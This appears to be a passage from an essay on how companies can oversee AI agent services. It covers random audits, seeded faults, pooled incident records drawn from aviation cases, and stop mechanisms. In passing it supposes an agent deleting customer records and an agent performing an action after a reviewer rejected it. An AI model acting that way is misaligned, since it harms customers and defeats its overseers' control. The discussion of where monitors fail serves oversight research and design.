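A more fundamental objection is that agents will become reliable enough not to need human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes progress nobody has demonstrated, and that some failures arise because users want conflicting things. They add that training on human approval can't be the whole solution if the people giving that approval are getting worse at judging.

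This reply understates how much reliability could help. Suppose an agent's fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, while its supervisors become careless and catch 20% of faults instead of 40%. The share of work with an uncaught fault still falls from 6% to 0.8%, so a company would be right to prefer the second arrangement. But it would have to know that the fault rate had really fallen, and careless supervisors' approvals would look much the same at either rate.

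## Arrangements that let exception handlers detect systemic faults

A company that wants to know how often its agents go wrong has to check some of the work nobody questioned. Handlers can't do this from their queue, so the company has to give them or someone else the time and access to do it.

### Random audits of unflagged work

Suppose an AI agent service handles 5,000 tasks a week and escalates 250 of them to people. Each week, someone at the company also checks a random sample of 300 of the other 4,750 to see whether the agent did them properly.

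If all 300 are fine, some of the unchecked tasks may still be bad. When a share *p* of the unescalated tasks is bad, the chance that 300 random picks include none of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is just under 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of these tasks are bad, or about 47 a week. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the bad share at about 3/*n* when *n* random checks find nothing wrong. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

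If six of the 300 are bad, the best estimate is 2%, or about 95 bad tasks a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 204.

Even if the handlers deal with all 250 escalated tasks perfectly, that doesn't show how many bad tasks went through without escalation. As at the parcel depot, their record would look the same whether the number was 95 or 475 a week.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI "judges" that grade medical notes written by other AI systems. A judge can't refer a failure it doesn't recognise, so auditors also need to review a random sample of the cases it doesn't refer. The paper also recommends hiding the judge's verdict from auditors. It cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

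An audit can also change which cases reach people. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI decisions that come with a confidence score. A person checks every decision whose score is below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with a small probability, say 5%. An error found in a spot check counts as 20, because on average 19 others like it went undetected, and the threshold rises sharply so that people see more cases. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly.

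The researchers prove that the share of errors nobody checks settles close to whatever target the company chooses, even if the confidence scores are poor. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because part of its margin is 1 divided by the product of the spot-check probability and the expected number of errors. With 5% spot checks, that part alone is 20 percentage points after 100 errors and 2 points after 1,000.

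The main drawback is the time audits take. At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. The company could audit 75 tasks a week and combine four weeks' results, but it would then need a month instead of a week to gather the same information.

### What an audit can miss

Random audits are poor at finding rare catastrophes. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's records in one task out of 10,000. This would happen about once every two weeks among the unescalated tasks, and the audit would have a 6% chance of including each case. On average, the auditors would take almost eight months to find one, by which time about 16 customers would have lost their records.

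Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend sampling and analyzing high-risk cases separately, because these cases don't represent the rest. The service could check every task in which the agent deleted something. For harm this serious, requiring permission before the agent deletes records would be better still, since an audit finds the damage only afterwards.

Auditors also miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical appointments, cites a comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of them. Some of the difference may be false alarms, and a vendor has reason to favour its own product. But if auditors recognise only a quarter of bad tasks, then even after a clean sample of 300, up to about 4% of tasks could be bad, or 190 a week.

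Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of children's health advice in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. They point out that no way of combining the judges' verdicts removes the errors the judges share. They therefore want someone to check a sample of the cases on which reviewers agreed, even when disagreement is what triggers a closer look. This check will still fail if the person doing it has the same blind spot. The company then needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the work, such as a bank balance or a customer's complaint.

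### Planting faults to see who finds them

A company can measure what share of faults its staff miss by planting known faults in the work they check. Natural faults are usually too scarce for this. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a random sample of 100 outputs contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the reviewer's detection rate by 50 percentage points.

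Suppose the agent service adds five seeded faults a week to its auditors' sample. After 12 weeks, the auditors have caught 36 of the 60, or 60%, give or take about 13 points. If they also catch 60% of real bad tasks and find six in a sample of 300, the sample probably contained about ten. The company would then raise its estimate from 95 bad tasks a week to about 158.

Handlers need a different test, because they never see unescalated work. The company can put a silent fault into a case that reaches them for another reason. For instance, the agent might escalate a refund for exceeding a limit, and the company might seed it with the wrong recipient. A handler who checks only the amount will miss the fault. The company has to keep a list of its seeded faults and, before the work goes out, remove any that nobody caught.

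Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers respond to missed faults with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that testing people with seeded faults is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge individuals. People then have a reason to get good at spotting seeded faults, which may not make them better at spotting real ones.

Reviewers who catch familiar faults won't necessarily catch new ones. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tested an automated observer that reads an AI agent system's output for fluent but false content. Its fixed rules caught all six examples of fault patterns Wu had built them to recognise and none of the four new ones. Human reviewers may be more flexible, but somebody outside the team should invent at least some of the seeded faults.

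In 1983, Bainbridge objected to the common suggestion of using artificial failures to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Her objection is a good argument against planting enough faults to keep people alert, but measurement needs far fewer. Five a week adds little to the roughly 95 bad tasks that the agent service already produces. But in a plant whose automation fails once a year, five a week would make nearly every failure an operator saw fake, and he might reasonably assume that the next one was too. Such a plant should keep seeded faults in a simulator. Elsewhere, staff should know that faults are seeded and see the results afterwards, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can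 miss a silent defect and still feel confident.

### A pooled record that somebody has to answer

Pooling handlers' records reveals small changes that no single handler could notice, but only if somebody reads the pooled records and has to act on them. Nobody effectively read and acted on such records before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on both aircraft.

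Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, sets out its analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Air traffic controllers do much more than handle exceptions, but like exception handlers they deal with cases one at a time, in their case conflicts between aircraft. Some controllers at DCA had also found the systemic fault, which was that a helicopter route passed beneath the approach to one runway, with as little as 75 feet between a helicopter at its maximum permitted height and a landing plane.

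After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. Members did not recall senior management explaining why this didn't happen. The group also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" is a term for movement on the ground.

There was plenty of data. Michigan Public (2025) reports that airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Over about three years, one FAA program selected 874 events around the airport for review. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls. According to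 Homendy, the reviews were subjective and mostly concerned whether anyone had broken the rules.

A named person should therefore own the record and look for patterns as well as breaches. The owner should have to answer every proposal from the front line by a set date, with reasons, and should be able to change the cause or pass the proposal to someone who can. Gaube and colleagues also want organisations to assign these responsibilities explicitly. If the owner doesn't answer, the proposal should go automatically to a more senior manager, because naming an owner doesn't by itself prevent proposals from being ignored.

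I know of no study that measures how much a named owner helps. There is some evidence that telling people what the record contains helps. One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. The arrangement mostly takes the owner's time, plus the time engineers spend investigating patterns that turn out to be chance.

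### Why pilots report to NASA

A pooled record contains only what people are willing to report. In 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a program for pilots and others to report safety problems. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the program had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union said reports must not go to the FAA, which could punish the union's members.

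NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System at the FAA's request since April 1976. The system's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), traces it to the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, whose crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

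Today, anyone who works in aviation can send in a report. According to the system's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each one within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, may phone the sender for details, and remove identifying information. If the report describes a hazard, they alert an organisation that can address it.

In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

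The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to corrections that handlers can rarely make. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge an "X" on a piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't think the area was in use. Other effects are harder to establish, and according to the newsletter, the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more incidents or just more people willing to describe them.

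NASA's system also has no authority to correct the problems reported to it. It and several other systems had received reports of close calls near Reagan National. A separate body can get people to report problems, but someone with power over the cause still has to act on the reports.

Companies that use the same AI model are in a similar position to the airlines in 1974. If the model tends to make a particular mistake, each company's supervisors may see it a few times and warn only their colleagues. A neutral body could pool their reports, though it would need experienced staff to read them and a promise from the model's developer to reply.

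### Stopping the system, and staying in practice

Handlers who find a serious fault may need to stop the system before anyone knows the cause. Toyota's cord lets workers do this on the production line. With AI agents, a reviewer's rejection may have less effect than it appears to. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, in which the system can record a rejection and carry on, from a gate that prevents the next step. A company can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether the agent performs it anyway.

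Employees also have to believe they won't suffer for using the stop. Controllers at Reagan National said they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns. But some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist wouldn't talk to investigators until her retirement was final. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit when work is approved, and that employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

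Handlers who can stop the agent service will sometimes stop it needlessly and delay tasks. If the service runs day and night, a one-hour stop delays about 30 tasks, so five needless stops of that length delay about 150. If a bad update makes a fifth of all tasks go wrong, stopping the service one day sooner prevents about 143 bad tasks. Since a bad task usually does more harm than a late one, the company should tolerate several false alarms for each real one. It can reduce the delays by letting handlers stop one type of task and leave the rest running.

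Handlers also need to know the work to recognise that something is wrong. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach them how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also said that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

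Mitchell and colleagues propose the equivalent for AI, with people regularly doing the underlying task without it. There is little direct evidence for any particular amount of practice, although the Sheffield operators' success at preventing stops suggests that working on the machine itself is valuable. An agent service could combine practice with its audits by having the auditor do a task herself before looking at the agent's answer, so that the answer couldn't influence her. This takes longer than reading finished work, so it may be realistic for only 20 or 30 of the 300 tasks.

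### Faults that only customers see

An audit of finished work can't find a task that never started, but the person waiting for the result may notice that it's missing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an earlier study by Wu, examined 22 silent failures in one AI agent system. In one of these failures, a new daily analysis never ran because someone had forgotten the last setup step.

People reading the output as ordinary users discovered about 70% of these failures. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks detected nothing wrong during most of them. The study excluded anything the tests had caught, so it understates how effective they were. The system was also small and run by the person who studied it. In a large company, the customer who notices a problem and the engineer who could fix it have probably never spoken.

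Complaints usually go to customer service staff, who apologise, issue a refund and close the case, which makes a pattern of faults harder to see. The company should also enter each complaint in the pooled record, next to the automated agent's log of the task, so that the owner can see which complaints concern work that raised no flag. People who aren't customers also need a way to report faults, as the Austin school district did when Waymo's cars passed its stopped buses.

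Complaints are noisy, and many customers never complain. To find faults that complaints miss, Wu's operators spent half an hour a week using the product, which catches problems that customers notice but never mention. Neither method exposes faults that users can't see, such as a security hole.

### Telling whether a team overlooks or oversees

The usual measures of exception handling, such as speed and accuracy on flagged cases, don't show whether a team detects systemic faults, but the other five measures in this table would. The figures are for two invented teams, each supervising an agent service for a year.

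| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases handled correctly | 99% | 96% |
| Known systemic faults that handlers found first | 1 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Median time from first occurrence to a changed cause | 94 days | 16 days |
| Seeded silent faults caught | 3 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Times handlers stopped the system | 0 | 9 |
| Stops that led to a changed cause | 0 | 4 |

Team A makes fewer mistakes in its queue, which is the measure most managers would look at, but it overlooks nearly everything else. Team B makes a few more mistakes, perhaps because it spends time on other things, but it is clearly part of a working system of oversight.

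To fill in the second row, the company has to record who discovered each fault and how. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a similar record for their research. For random samples of AI-generated work, they would record each defect, whether a person had reviewed the work, and whether the defect was found during review, after review, or only once the work was in use. The paper rates this as difficult, partly because people and AI often produce the work together.

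The time taken to correct a fault's cause is more informative when divided into detection time and response time. In Wu's earlier study, silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair, so that system needed better detection. At Reagan National, the delay was in the response. The controllers' group proposed moving the route after the near-collision in 2013, but the FAA did not remove that stretch of it until March 2025, six weeks after the crash.

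A year without stops can mean that nothing serious happened or that nobody dared to stop the system. The company can tell these apart by checking whether any faults it later discovered should have led to a stop. For each stop, it should record whether the cause changed, whether there was no fault, and what happened to the person who stopped the system. If Team B's managers had reprimanded people for the five stops that led to no change, the team would probably make fewer than nine stops next year.

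None of these numbers should become a target. Handlers with a quota of stops will stop the system for trivial reasons, and a team under pressure to find faults first may keep quiet about what customers have already reported. The count of known faults depends on how hard the company looks. When it introduces random audits, that count will probably rise and the handlers' share of discoveries may fall, even if the handlers work exactly as before. The catch rate on seeded faults is the fairest year-to-year comparison, as long as those faults stay about equally hard to find.
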